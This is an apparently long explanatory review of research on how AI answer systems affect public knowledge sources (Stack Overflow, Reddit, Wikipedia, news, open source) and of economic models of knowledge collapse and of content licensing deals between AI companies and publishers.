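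The first studies measured only the beginning of the decline in Stack Overflow posts. *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2023) compared weekly posts on Stack Overflow with posts on four platforms that ChatGPT was less likely to affect. It estimated that ChatGPT had reduced posting by 15.6%, and the 2024 version put the reduction at 25% within six months. This method cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of anything else that happened only to Stack Overflow. That was a serious objection to the early estimates, but the number of questions fell by more than 90% in three years, and it is harder to think of another event that would explain a fall that large.

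### Were the lost questions worth anything?

If most of the missing questions already had answers, the public has lost very little, because another question about how to get out of an infinite loop adds almost nothing to the site.

In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied Stack Overflow questions about the programming language Python posted between late 2020 and late 2025. They randomly sampled 30 questions a day and used an AI model to sort them by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 6.7% three years later, while advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%. The shift away from basic questions was concentrated in topics on which Stack Overflow already had a lot of material that AI models could learn from. They conclude that easy knowledge is eroding first while more complex knowledge "persists".

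But these are shares of a collapsing total. If the Python figures held for the whole site, users posted about 17,000 advanced questions a month in 2022 and about 1,800 in December 2025. This estimate is rough, and the AI model will have misjudged some questions, but only large errors would change the conclusion that advanced questions fell by roughly 90%. Basic questions fell by more than 99%. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also found no significant change in the votes posts received in the first months after ChatGPT's release. Votes should have improved on average if only worthless posts had disappeared.

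Stack Overflow has lost an enormous number of duplicate questions and a great many hard ones. Even the loss of hard questions is mainly a loss of sharing. Programmers presumably still solve the problems, often with a chatbot, but the solutions stay in private conversations. The next person loses little if the chatbot worked out the answer from a manual, because they can get it the same way. But if the programmer found a fix that the chatbot could not, and didn't post it anywhere, the next person has to start again. Nobody appears to have measured how often that happens, and without that figure we can't tell how much knowledge has been lost.

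### Reddit, Wikipedia and the news

Other places where people share knowledge have held up better. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 Reddit communities where people ask for practical advice, on topics like law, personal finance or computer trouble, with 90 hobby communities, where most posts are photographs, projects and chat that a chatbot could not easily replace. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, posts in the advice communities rose by 5.1% relative to the hobby communities, compared with the same months a year earlier. That rise could be chance, but the margin of error rules out a fall of more than 3.4%.

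Ibrahim and Zaki also repeated the analysis at 66 earlier dates, before ChatGPT could have had any effect, and often found apparent effects as large as those in published studies. For instance, communities where people ask questions out of curiosity had been losing about 18% of their posts a year for at least five years before ChatGPT's release, so the 18% they lost afterward may not reflect people turning to chatbots.

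Few people used chatbots regularly in early 2023, so the six-month result might have come too soon to show an effect. In 2024 and 2025, posting in the advice communities was 24% higher relative to the hobby communities than before ChatGPT. This rise is weak evidence of how chatbots affected posting, because Google had meanwhile struck a licensing deal with Reddit and launched AI Overviews, which often cite Reddit. It still makes a large hidden decline unlikely. AI-written posts could have disguised a decline, but detection software suggested that their share had grown only two or three percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones.

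Ibrahim and Zaki cite a 2024 study by Burtch, Lee and Chen that found no decline in posting on Reddit's communities for software developers. These developers had the same access to ChatGPT as Stack Overflow's users, so the difference in posting probably comes from the sites themselves. Burtch and colleagues suggest that people come to communities like Reddit's partly for recognition and shared experience, which a chatbot does not replace. Stack Overflow discouraged conversation and offered little besides answers.

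Wikipedia's readership has fallen, but editing has not. By Henner's figures, edits rose by 37% between 2016 and 2025, and he considers the encyclopedia better than ever. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) summarizes the research as showing that AI has had mixed effects on Wikipedia's readership and "muted effects on editing". Edit counts may overstate what people contribute, however, because an edit can be as small as a corrected comma and, according to the same paper, AI has written a growing share of the text in new articles.

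The decline in new editors is more worrying. Monthly registrations fell from 317,000 in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, a 36% drop. Many editors begin as readers who notice a mistake and fix it, so a fall in visits could reduce editing years later, when too few new editors have replaced the experienced ones who leave. But the decline in registrations began well before ChatGPT, and so far the remaining editors have made up for it by editing more.

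For news, the best evidence is about jobs, which are only a rough guide to how much reporting gets done. In *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production*, Zhao and Berman (2025) found that traffic to news publishers fell moderately after August 2024, but they found no sign yet that AI was replacing editorial staff. Job figures would not show whether those staff were writing quick articles instead of investigations.

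### Sites that shut out AI crawlers

Knowledge can also become less available even when people produce as much of it as before. AI companies collect text with crawlers, programs that visit web pages and copy them. Website owners used to tolerate crawlers because search engines sent them visitors. AI companies give them much less in return. According to a figure from the internet company Cloudflare, cited by Henner, Anthropic's crawlers fetched nearly 50,000 pages for every visitor Anthropic sent back. Crawlers also use server capacity, which costs money.

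Many website owners have responded by restricting access. Longpre and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, examined the instructions that websites give to crawlers, using C4, a large collection of web text used to train AI models. In the year from 2023 to 2024, websites put more than 5% of the text in C4 off limits, and more than 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. In July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. Wikipedia remains free for anyone to copy, but the Wikimedia Foundation plans to protect its servers better against abuse by bots.

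These restrictions do not stop people from reading a page, and crawlers can ignore written instructions. But an owner who tells all crawlers to stay away also shuts out web archives and university researchers, who never drew visitors away from the site. Blocking may not help the owner either. Zhao and Berman estimated that large news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost 14% of their human traffic compared with publishers that did not. Publishers chose whether to block, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the result does not support the idea that blocking brings readers back.

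## Could AI undermine the sources it depends on?

An AI answer system can list a new drug's side effects only if someone has studied them and published the results. If its answers take away the income or the motives behind that work, the system and everyone else will have less to draw on later. Since 2025, economists have built several mathematical models of this loop. They chose most of the numbers for illustration or borrowed them from other settings, so the models can show how the loop would work and whether knowledge would shrink a little or disappear, but not that it is happening. The models also suggest different remedies. Money helps a newspaper that has lost its advertising income, but it may not help a forum whose users no longer ask questions.

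### News that depends on visits

Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet model news producers that earn advertising revenue in proportion to the time people spend on their sites. More reporting attracts more time, but less than proportionally, and each extra story costs more than the one before. Producers add stories until the next one would cost more than it earns. If they all report truthfully and all readers value news equally, the amount of new information is

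I = [(1 − λ) × v ÷ c]^(1/(ε − σ))

Here 1 − λ is the share of search time people spend on producers' own sites, v is how much they value new information, and c is the level of production costs. The exponent ε describes how fast costs rise with output, and σ describes how fast attention rises with output.

Suppose ε is 2 and σ is 0.5, so the outer exponent is two-thirds. If AI halves direct visits, new information falls to 0.5^(2/3), or about 63% of its former level. It falls by less than half because producers cut the most expensive stories first and each remaining story gets more attention. If AI also halves production costs, new information does not fall. That may happen for stories based on court records, but is less likely for stories that depend on persuading a witness to talk.

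Google Search traffic to publishers fell 34% in a year, according to Chartbeat figures in Axios' *The digital world disruption* (2026). A publisher that had relied on Google for half its visits would lose 17% of its total visits and, with these exponents, cut its reporting by about 12%.

The damage can grow over time because reporters build on what is already known. When little is known, new information is expensive to find, so a shrinking stock of information can discourage the reporting that would renew it. In the numerical example behind Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's graphs, the stock settles at 6.2 units if people spend 80% of their search time on producers' sites, 5.0 units at 60%, and 3.5 units at 50%. At 49%, new reporting cannot replace information as fast as it goes stale, whatever the size of the stock, so the stock falls to zero.

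The 49% comes from numbers chosen to draw a graph, so it is not a forecast. The stock reaches zero partly because the model leaves out subscriptions and public funding, which would keep some reporters employed. But the example shows that a moderate decline can come shortly before a collapse.

AI could also reduce reporting without diverting visits from news producers. If it spreads news instantly, being the first to know is worth less, and so is gathering news. Readers might still end up better informed, because each can reach a larger share of the news, even if less is produced. AI might also help producers, since some studies have found that news aggregators increase people's overall appetite for news, which can send producers more visitors.

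The model also covers false news, which is cheaper to produce. If all readers value information equally, producers stick to the truth only when the share of readers who can spot a lie plus the cost of a lie as a fraction of the cost of a true story is more than 1. If 60% of readers can spot lies and a lie costs half as much as a true story, the sum is 1.1 and nobody lies. If AI cuts the cost of a lie to 30% of the cost of a true story, the sum falls to 0.9 and, with σ at 0.5, about 59% of new information is false. The jump is so large partly because producers in the model have no reputation to lose. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet want the law to hold platforms accountable for what they spread and to protect producers' intellectual property.

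### Content that no longer pays for its replacement

Chan (2026), in *AI and the Collapse of the www*, calls information that cannot sustain itself "subcritical", a term from nuclear physics. A chain reaction is subcritical if each event triggers fewer than one more on average. A website that earns $1.20 from visitors for every dollar it spends on articles can keep replacing them as they go out of date. If it loses more than a sixth of that income, it becomes subcritical. Each dollar it spends then brings back less than a dollar, so it can afford a little less every year.

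In Chan's model, an AI platform that gives too little weight to future content sends too few visitors to its sources. This can make information that is costly to produce subcritical, even if the content is truthful, the answers are accurate and users are rational. Visits also provide evidence about which sources are good, so fewer visits make ordinary search worse, which drives more people to AI.

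Chan's main remedy for the lost income is a visitor-replacement royalty, which would pay sites for the visits that AI answers displace. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, AI Overviews displaced about 23 visits for every 100 searches that triggered an Overview. At two cents a visit, the royalty on those 100 searches would be 46 cents. Someone would have to keep repeating such experiments, because displaced visits can't be observed directly.

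Keystone-topic compensation would fund topics that much other information depends on. For example, a technical table of drug interactions may get few visits even if hundreds of popular health articles rely on it, so a royalty based on visits would pay its producer very little. Neither payment restores the lost evidence about quality, so Chan also proposes audits, including checks on where an answer's information came from.

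Royalties would help a site like Wikipedia less, because it does not sell advertising. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* points out that losing readers can still reduce the recognition that motivates people to contribute.

Peyronnet (2026), in *When Search Eats the Web*, gives an explicit threshold for the part of the web that AI crawlers can read. Its content loses a fraction d of its value each year, while publishers renew it at a rate n that depends on their income from visits. Renewal slows as the total approaches a limit K, set by things like readers' attention. If n is greater than d, the total settles at

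K × (1 − d/n)

With renewal at 30% a year and decay at 10%, the stock of knowledge settles at two-thirds of its limit. If AI answers halve the renewal rate to 15%, it settles at one-third. If they push the rate below 10%, the stock shrinks to nothing.

An AI company that plans ahead stays below this threshold to avoid destroying the sources it depends on, but one that cares only about the quality of today's answers may cross it. When there are several such companies, each bears only part of the harm it does, and Peyronnet finds that they move closer to the threshold as their number grows. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet likewise suggest that a monopolist would hold back where competitors might not. This conflicts with regulators' usual preference for more competition.

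Peyronnet also expects the best publishers to block crawlers first. Suppose the best publisher earns $1 from search visits, or 60 cents from subscribers and licences if it blocks crawlers, and that blocking costs 10 cents. Blocking leaves it with 50 cents, so it blocks once AI answers take more than half of its search income. A publisher a third as good earns a third as much either way but pays the same 10 cents, so it doesn't block until they take more than 70%. The crawlable web gets worse as the best publishers leave it, but they keep producing. Readers who can't pay lose access to their work, whereas if a publisher closes, everyone loses the work it would have produced.

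### Software that more people use and fewer people support

Open-source developers can lose income in the same way, except that AI also makes their work easier. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) studies "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program and an AI agent builds it, choosing and combining free software packages. In their model, developers invest in writing a package, find out how good it is, and release it if the expected rewards cover the cost of documenting and maintaining it. Those rewards, such as consulting work and reputation, come from people who use the package directly, and someone whose agent uses it may never learn its name.

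When only developers use AI, open source benefits because software is cheaper to write, so developers start more projects and release better packages. But if users also adopt AI and 70% of use goes through agents, developers' average reward per user falls by 70%, while development costs fall by only about 12%. With Koren and colleagues' preferred parameter values, developers then release 70% fewer packages. Agents make each package about 49% more useful, but users are still about 36% worse off overall, mainly because they have far fewer packages to choose from.

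This result depends on users switching between direct use and AI more readily than they switch between packages. If they switched more readily between packages, they would gain. Koren and colleagues base their estimates on experiments with coding assistants and a study of video games, which are weak evidence about open source.

They also assume that the cost of releasing a package stays fixed. If agents cut the work of documentation and maintenance by 70%, the number of released packages would not fall, but their quality would, unless writing software also became much cheaper. Agents may well do much of that work, but AI has also created more of it. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, said that 20% of the security reports the project received in 2025 were AI-generated "slop", which volunteers spent hours checking.

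With 70% of use going through agents, developers would start as many projects as before only if income per user fell by no more than 11%. If all their income depended on use, people who use agents would have to bring in at least 84% as much as direct users. Koren and colleagues propose that AI companies, like Spotify, share subscription revenue among the packages their agents use, which the companies can already track. Without such payments, 84% of developers' income would have to come from sources that don't depend on use, such as grants and business contracts. Koren and colleagues think many projects fall well short of this. However, organizations contribute an estimated $7.7 billion a year to open source, mostly in employees' time, so a package that a large company maintains for its own use is much safer than a one-person project.

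### Questions that never reach a forum

People often contribute to public forums without pay. *When AI Improves Answers but Slows Knowledge Creation* (Sun, 2026) models a forum where people post problems and solve one another's. The solutions form a public archive that gradually goes out of date. AI can slow the archive's growth by solving problems before anyone posts them and by giving the people who answer questions better uses for their time.

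Suppose users of a forum post 1,000 questions a month and solve 70% of them, adding 700 solutions to its archive. If AI privately solves 400 of these, users post only the other 600, and the archive gains 420 solutions at the same success rate. If some of the best contributors also leave and the success rate drops to 50%, the archive gains only 300. A smaller archive can make the forum less useful, and Sun finds that the two effects can reinforce each other until the archive is stuck at a low level.

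AI also changes which questions reach the forum. The ones it can answer disappear first, which fits the growing share of advanced questions on Stack Overflow. Losing the answers to easy questions may not matter much, but Sun's model is about questions whose solutions would have added to public knowledge.

If the forum is losing questions to AI, it can ask people to publish the solutions they reach with a chatbot. In the example, this could recover up to 400 solutions a month, but it would not bring back the contributors who used to solve the problems that AI cannot. To address that loss, Sun recommends measures that keep contributors engaged.

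Sun uses the share of posted questions that get solved to identify which problem a busy forum has. If the number of questions falls while that share holds steady or rises, AI is mainly solving problems privately. If both fall, contributors are leaving as well. On a real forum, the share might also fall because the remaining questions are harder, so the comparison should be between questions of similar difficulty.

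### Public knowledge as a by-product of private effort

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what people learn while doing their own work. A doctor needs general knowledge, such as how a disease develops, and specific knowledge about the patient. In the model, specific knowledge is useless without general knowledge. Working through a difficult case teaches the doctor about the patient and also adds slightly to what the profession knows. The doctor makes the effort for the patient's sake, because one doctor's addition to general knowledge is too small to affect their own work.

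Now an AI agent gives good advice about each patient. Doctors put in less effort. Their decisions may still be better for a while, but the profession learns less, and its general knowledge goes out of date as diseases and treatments change. With less general knowledge, studying a patient's case is less useful, so doctors put in even less effort.

Whether this ends in collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, which is the percentage by which effort changes when the payoff to it changes by 1%. The critical value is 4. Let X be the stock of general knowledge, measured by how precisely people know the facts they share. When X is small, the payoff to effort is proportional to √X, so with an elasticity of k, effort is proportional to X^(k/2). The effort needed to keep the stock from shrinking is proportional to X². If k is more than 4, effort falls faster than the effort needed as X shrinks,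 so the stock can collapse.

With an elasticity of 6, for example, halving a small stock reduces effort to an eighth but the effort needed for upkeep only to a quarter, so the stock keeps shrinking. With an elasticity of 2, effort falls by half, which is more than enough for the stock to recover.

When the elasticity is below 4, more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge, but the level always settles above zero. When the elasticity is above 4, a society that starts with too little general knowledge loses it all, and one that starts with more can keep a high level only while AI's accuracy stays below a threshold. Past that threshold, general knowledge disappears whatever its starting level. Just before the threshold it is still well above zero, so there would again be little warning of the decline.

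In both cases, people are best off with AI that is less than perfectly accurate. If they already have a rough idea of their own situation before they study it or ask the AI, they benefit from greater accuracy up to a single turning point, beyond which better advice is worth less than the general knowledge it displaces. If the elasticity is above 4 and people pool their knowledge very widely, the best level is more than 80% of the accuracy at which knowledge collapses, so a regulator aiming for it would have little room for error.

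Acemoglu and colleagues propose "garbling", which means deliberately making AI's advice less precise. If knowledge has already run down, a regulator would suppress the advice completely until knowledge recovered, then allow the best level of accuracy. They also find that better ways of pooling what people learn always help, by making each person's effort count for more. But the gains come slowly, with each tenfold increase in the number of people who pool their knowledge raising the AI accuracy that society can tolerate by only about the same fixed amount.

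### Can AI replenish the stock itself?

In the basic version of this model, AI adds nothing to general knowledge. It does more in other models, but its role is still limited. AI makes reporting cheaper in Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model and writes code in Koren and colleagues' model, but people remain responsible for producing new work in both. In Sun's model, AI solves problems but leaves no public record of the solutions.

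In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) consider this the weakest assumption in Acemoglu and colleagues' model. They point to AlphaFold, an AI system whose protein structure predictions are available to all biologists. AI can also help people share more of what they learn, for example by turning a doctor's notes on an unusual case into a publishable report.

Suppose a field has 100 units of knowledge, loses 10% of them a year, and gains 10 units a year from people's work. If AI reduces people's contribution to 6 units a year but adds 4, the stock stays at 100. If AI adds only 2, the stock eventually shrinks to 80, and if it adds 8, the stock eventually grows to 140.

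Acemoglu and colleagues extend their model to let AI generate some general knowledge without human effort. The stock of general knowledge then no longer falls to zero, but it can still fall a long way unless AI's contribution perfectly substitutes for people's. How well AI can substitute for people will vary by field. AI can work on a proof using what is already published, but it cannot report what a council decided last night unless someone recorded it. There is therefore more reason to worry about collapse in local news than in mathematics.

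### Would people stop learning?

Nobody has measured the elasticity on which the collapse depends, and 4 is a high value. At 4, a 10% drop in the payoff to learning cuts effort by about a third. Economists usually estimate the elasticity of working hours with respect to pay at well below 1, although it is easier to skip some reading than to work fewer hours.

Kallel and El Louadi argue that the elasticity of learning effort differs between occupations. Doctors, lawyers and engineers have to keep learning because of licensing rules, legal liability and their reputations, and many also enjoy it. Acemoglu and colleagues make a similar point about medicine, where compulsory years of training make effort less elastic. A single figure for all of society doesn't capture these differences. Knowledge could collapse in a field where learning is optional and tedious but survive in medicine.

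Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that everyone in the model is the same age and has the same motives. Real societies include older experts who teach and check other people's work for reasons other than the private payoff that AI replaces. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, who in many societies pass on skills and help feed children who are not their own. Even a few such people would keep adding some knowledge, so the total could not stay at zero.

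This is a good objection to the prediction of total collapse, but a small inflow might only keep the low point slightly above zero. Experts also start as beginners, and if AI does the work young doctors now learn from, there may be fewer experts to play this role in thirty years.

Kallel and El Louadi also recall that people have raised similar alarms before. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful, but writing extended memory instead. They accept that AI may be different, because it can do the reasoning as well as store the results, so the precedent is a reason to doubt the current alarm but does not refute it.

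Their objection to garbling is stronger. No company wants to make its own product worse, and users could switch to a more accurate rival. A worldwide limit on accuracy would require governments to agree on how to measure it and to check one another's companies. Rules for a single profession are more realistic, since regulators already restrict how some professionals give advice. Kallel and El Louadi prefer to improve the pooling of knowledge, which does not require limiting AI.

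### What would tell the models apart

The most useful test would be to compensate producers for the visits they lose to AI, without restoring the visits, and see whether they produce as much as before. If lost income is the problem, as in the models of news, websites and open source, their output should recover. If the problem is that people have stopped learning or posting questions, paying publishers should make little difference. Researchers would need to assign payments at random or compare similar producers, because producers that negotiate their own payments may already have been doing better.

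Sun's comparison of the number of questions with the share that get solved is easier to make for forums. Stack Overflow's monthly question counts are not enough on their own, because they don't show how many questions went unanswered.

Acemoglu and colleagues' model implies that people should contribute less to public knowledge where AI advice is accurate and learning is optional, and that the drop should be smaller where professional rules require learning. Kallel and El Louadi suggest comparing teams that adopt AI at different times and counting what each team shares publicly. They also expect AI's advice to get worse as general knowledge declines, and call this the model's most distinctive prediction. But in the basic model, AI's accuracy is fixed, while people lose the background knowledge they need to use its advice. Researchers should therefore look for worse decisions even where the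 advice has not deteriorated.

Counting public contributions can also mislead, because knowledge may have moved into private conversations instead of disappearing. AI companies hold many of those conversations, and Kallel and El Louadi suggest that researchers seek agreements to study such data.

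## How much will AI companies pay producers by agreement?

Several of these models imply that AI companies should pay their sources, and some companies already do. The largest known deals are worth tens of millions of dollars a year, but most producers receive little or nothing. An AI company has reason to pay a producer that can withhold something the company wants or might win a lawsuit against it, but many useful sources can neither withhold their information nor expect to win in court.

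### Ways to charge

The largest deals usually give an AI company access to a publisher's archive and new articles for several years. Meta signed seven such deals in December 2025, with publishers including CNN, Fox News and People Inc. (Davies, 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*). The publishers have disclosed little about the terms, but People Inc.'s chief innovation officer called its agreement an "all-you-can-eat flat access deal". Meta's three-year agreement with News Corp is reportedly worth up to $50 million a year.

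A flat fee suits a good that costs almost nothing to reuse. Once Meta has paid, it has no reason to ration its use of the articles, and the publisher has a predictable income to help pay for its newsroom. But each deal takes lawyers and months of negotiation, so such deals make sense mainly for large publishers.

A fee per crawl avoids the negotiation by charging each time a bot copies a page. *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* (Pachal, 2026) describes how the start-up TollBit sends bots to a gate where they can pay the site's price or leave. TollBit says more than 7,000 publisher sites use its technology. Cloudflare launched a similar service in 2025. But crawls are a poor measure of use, because a company can copy a page once and use it in a million answers, or never use it. Pachal cites research by the company AirOps which found that only about 15% of the pages ChatGPT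 retrieves end up in its final answers.

The going rate for a page is also very low. Exa, a data broker that crawls the web and sells access to what it finds, charges $1 for the full text of 1,000 pages. Even if a newspaper received that entire price, an investigation that cost $100,000 would need 100 million retrievals to recover its cost. *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price* (Pachal, 2026) puts the brokers' trade in scraped content at an estimated $1 billion and reports that very little of that money reaches newsrooms.

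The market is moving towards paying only when a page contributes to an answer. Cloudflare switched to this method in July 2026, and Google and Microsoft are testing versions of it. This ties payment more closely to use, but someone has to decide what counts as a contribution. As Pachal points out, a page can shape an answer that never cites it, and a page that is useless for one question may be essential for the next. The side-effects database might have an entry on a rare drug that a doctor needs only once every two years. Payment per use would bring in almost nothing for that entry, although much of a database's value comes from having such entries ready.

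### Google's pilot

Google has mostly stayed out of the large lump-sum deals that OpenAI and others signed with news publishers. Instead, it has been testing an "AI contribution pilot" (Davies and Guaglione, 2026, *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*). Publishers that join can leave at any time. They see a monthly earnings figure in Search Console, Google's dashboard for website owners, but Google does not explain how it calculates the figure.

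According to a Google help page quoted in *Google Paying About 100 Publishers 0.1% Of Ad Revenue* (Schwartz, 2026), a site earns money when its content "contributes significantly" to creating an answer in AI Overviews, AI Mode or the Gemini chatbot. Content that Google only links to, or uses only to confirm facts afterwards, earns nothing. This excludes some valuable work. If Gemini drafts an answer from a popular health blog and then checks it against the side-effects database, only the blog could earn money.

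By September 2026 Google was paying roughly 100 publishers, according to The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*. In that report, as Schwartz quotes it, one early participant earns more than $1 million a year, another earned $50,000 to $60,000 in a few months, and smaller sites earned less than $1,000 over several months. For several small and midsize sites, the payments were less than 0.1% of their advertising revenue.

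Such sites may be losing about a hundred times that much. Agarwal and Sen measured a 19% overall reduction in clicks. At that rate, a site that relied on Google for half its visits would lose nearly 10% of its total visits, and probably a similar share of its advertising revenue.

Google calls the pilot an early test of how to reward high-quality content, so the amounts may rise. Critics told Davies and Guaglione that it looked more like "a legal fig leaf". One participating executive told The Information that Google uses the content and then decides for itself what it was worth. Publishers also cannot easily withhold their content. As of June 2026, they could not keep their pages out of Google's AI answers without also hurting their visibility in search, according to Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026).

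### Are the large deals drying up?

In October 2026 Pachal wrote that the large agreements seemed to be slowing. A publishing executive had said that talks with AI companies had nearly stopped, and Katya Gorchinskaya, who built a database of AI use in newsrooms, considered the market for deals with model makers effectively closed. But a month later, Davies reported that Condé Nast, the publisher of *Vogue* and *The New Yorker*, had signed a multi-year deal with Meta. Meta is launching its AI assistant in more countries, where users ask about local news and sport, so it has a reason to keep buying content.

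These are anecdotes, and AI companies keep many of their deals confidential, so it is hard to tell how much the market has slowed. The evidence that the terms of the deals are changing is somewhat better. The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026) reports that Rob Kelly, who had logged 99 deals by September 2026, sees training rights fading from them. This may be because AI companies expect courts to let them train without permission, or because they care more about fresh material for their answers. Google may be an exception, since MediaPost's *Google Looks To Reportedly Broaden Publisher Licensing Deals* (2026) describes it as seeking permissions that would include training.

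A few companies receive substantial sums. People Inc. earned $52.7 million from "licensing and other" in the third quarter of 2026, although that includes payments from Apple News as well as Meta. Scott Purcell, co-founder of the independent publisher Man of Many, regards such deals as outliers and says in AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026) that anyone who expects them to save publishers is "absolutely kidding themselves".

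The deals have not protected publishers' traffic either. At first, publishers with direct agreements received noticeably more clicks from AI products than other publishers. Brookings reports that this advantage had almost disappeared by the end of 2025, as click-through rates from AI systems fell to about a sixth of their earlier level.

### What Wikimedia Enterprise sells

Wikipedia can't charge for permission to use its articles, because its licence already lets anyone copy the text, even commercially, provided they give credit and share any adapted version on the same terms. The Wikimedia Foundation therefore charges companies for delivery, through a service called Wikimedia Enterprise. The service offers the latest version of any article on request, hourly updated downloads of whole language editions, or a live stream of edits, according to the technology news site TechInformed. Its customers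 include Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity.

An AI company could collect the same text with its own crawler, but it would have to keep revisiting millions of pages to find the few that had changed, and separate the text from the page layout. With the live stream, a chatbot can pick up a correction soon after an editor makes it, instead of repeating vandalism for a week.

However, no customer will pay much more for this service than it would cost to do the job itself. Suppose Wikipedia is worth $100 million a year to an AI company that could build and run its own system for $2 million. Enterprise can then charge the company about $2 million, and the other $98 million of value doesn't affect the price.

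The Wikimedia Foundation could charge more if it made unpaid scraping harder. In April 2025 it reported that bots accounted for at least 65% of its most expensive traffic, and that demand for multimedia bandwidth had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because of scraping. Tighter limits would help recover those costs, but they could also hinder researchers and small projects that rely on free access. The Foundation has not said whether paid access will reduce the load from bots, and it has not published what its new partners pay.

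In the accounts for the year to June 2024, Enterprise brought in a little over $3 million, enough to cover about 2% of the Foundation's spending of roughly $178 million. The new customers have presumably increased that income, but even five times as much would cover only about a tenth of that spending. Donors pay for most of the rest.

### Why bargaining leaves gaps

Since copyright does not cover facts, an AI company can report what a minister did without paying the newspaper that uncovered it. The newspaper can sell only its wording, its archive and early access to its reporting.

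Small producers also tend to have close substitutes. Suppose ten websites explain the same disease equally well, and having at least one of them is worth $1 million a year to an AI company. If one site withdraws, the company still has nine, so it has no reason to pay any of them. Brookings finds that local newspapers, non-English publishers and individual journalists are effectively absent from the licensing market. Direct deals go mostly to well-known publishers, which are also the most able to sue. For instance, the Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its lawsuit against OpenAI with a commercial deal (Tobitt 2026, *Who's suing AI and who's signing*).

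If the work is openly available, AI companies can also free-ride on one another. Suppose the side-effects database is free to use and costs $1.5 million a year to update, and four AI companies each gain $600,000 a year from it. Together they gain $2.4 million, so the updates are worth paying for. But a company that paid the whole bill would lose $900,000, while its three rivals would benefit for nothing. Like Bob and Sally, each would rather wait for another to pay. One company might pay for exclusive access, but then its rivals' users would lose a database that could have served them at no extra cost.

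The law does not yet settle what AI companies have to pay for. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two American rulings from 2025. In Bartz v. Anthropic, the court ruled that training on books the company had bought was fair use, which requires no permission, but using books from pirate sites was not. In Kadrey v. Meta, a different court accepted training on pirated books as fair use, but stressed that better evidence from the plaintiffs could have changed the outcome. *NYT, AFP and Economist join SPUR coalition on AI use of news* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that *The New York Times* is still suing OpenAI and Microsoft, and that the US Justice Department has sided with OpenAI in one case.

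Uncertainty about how courts will rule affects prices. A publisher with a one-in-five chance of winning $100 million in court can reasonably ask for about $20 million to drop the case, whatever its articles are worth to chatbot users. A local newspaper that cannot afford to sue lacks this bargaining power.

### Why a powerful buyer underpays for original work

Dai and colleagues argue that clear property rights would not solve the problem, even if AI companies needed permission for everything and negotiating cost nothing, because a dominant buyer would still set prices too low. In their model, each creator's work is an imperfect estimate of the best answer to a question. Effort makes the estimate more precise, but each extra unit of effort costs the creator more than the last. The AI company announces its prices, and creators then decide how hard to work.

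Suppose a creator's work has little in common with anyone else's. Each unit of effort is worth $100 to the AI company, and the creator's cost for an extra unit rises steadily from nothing to $100 by the tenth. Ten units would be best for society. The company could get them by paying $100 a unit, but it would make no profit. If it pays $50, the creator supplies five units and the company keeps $50 on each, for a profit of $250. The company earns the most at this price, so the creator supplies half as much as would be best for society.

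Creators whose work closely resembles everyone else's are less affected. Society needs less effort from each of them to begin with, and if they all cut back, an extra unit of effort becomes more valuable, which discourages the company from lowering its price any further. In the model, when there are very many such creators, the value of extra effort falls with the square of the effort h that each one makes. The best level of effort and the level the company chooses then satisfy

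best: A/h² = c × h

company: A/h² = 2 × c × h

Here A measures how useful the work is and c measures how fast costs rise. The 2 appears because the company must pay more for every unit to get one more. It halves h³ rather than h, so effort falls only to 1/∛2, or about 79%, of the best level.

Dai and colleagues call this difference the "originality penalty". The term means that original creators' effort falls further below what would be best than other creators' effort does. It does not imply that the company offers original creators a lower price per unit.

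In a second version of the model, the company can't tell original work from routine work when it buys, so it pays one price for both. If nine of every ten pages add almost nothing to what the company already has, it can't afford to pay more per page than about a tenth of what an original page is worth, and original creators leave if they can earn more elsewhere. Better AI makes this worse, because routine creators rely on it more and their work becomes more alike.

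These results assume a single buyer with all the bargaining power. Competition between AI companies would probably raise prices, though perhaps not enough. The basic model also leaves out other income, such as subscriptions. A newspaper with loyal subscribers will not halve its reporting because an AI company pays half of what it should. In the second version, original creators leave only because the company ignores future profit and cannot judge originality. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that a company able to set separate prices could keep paying original creators well.

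### Payment that costs creators their customers

Paying creators can also unexpectedly push their work out of the market. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sells creators' work alongside an AI trained on it, as Shutterstock does with photographs. The model has two creators, one better than the other. If the platform does not pay for training data, both depend on sales of their work. The platform must then price that work low enough for the weaker creator to find some buyers, because a creator who leaves also withdraws their training data.

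Once creators receive a share of the AI revenue, the weaker one will stay even without selling anything. The platform can then raise the price of human work and steer buyers towards the AI. With one set of values that Luo and colleagues use as an illustration, the market changes as follows (prices are in arbitrary units):

| | No payment for data | Payment for data |
|---|---|---|
| Price of creators' work | 0.35 | 0.63 |
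| Price of AI work | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Buyers choosing the better creator | 35% | 7.5% |
| Buyers choosing the weaker creator | 5% | 0% |
| Buyers choosing AI | 60% | 92.5% |

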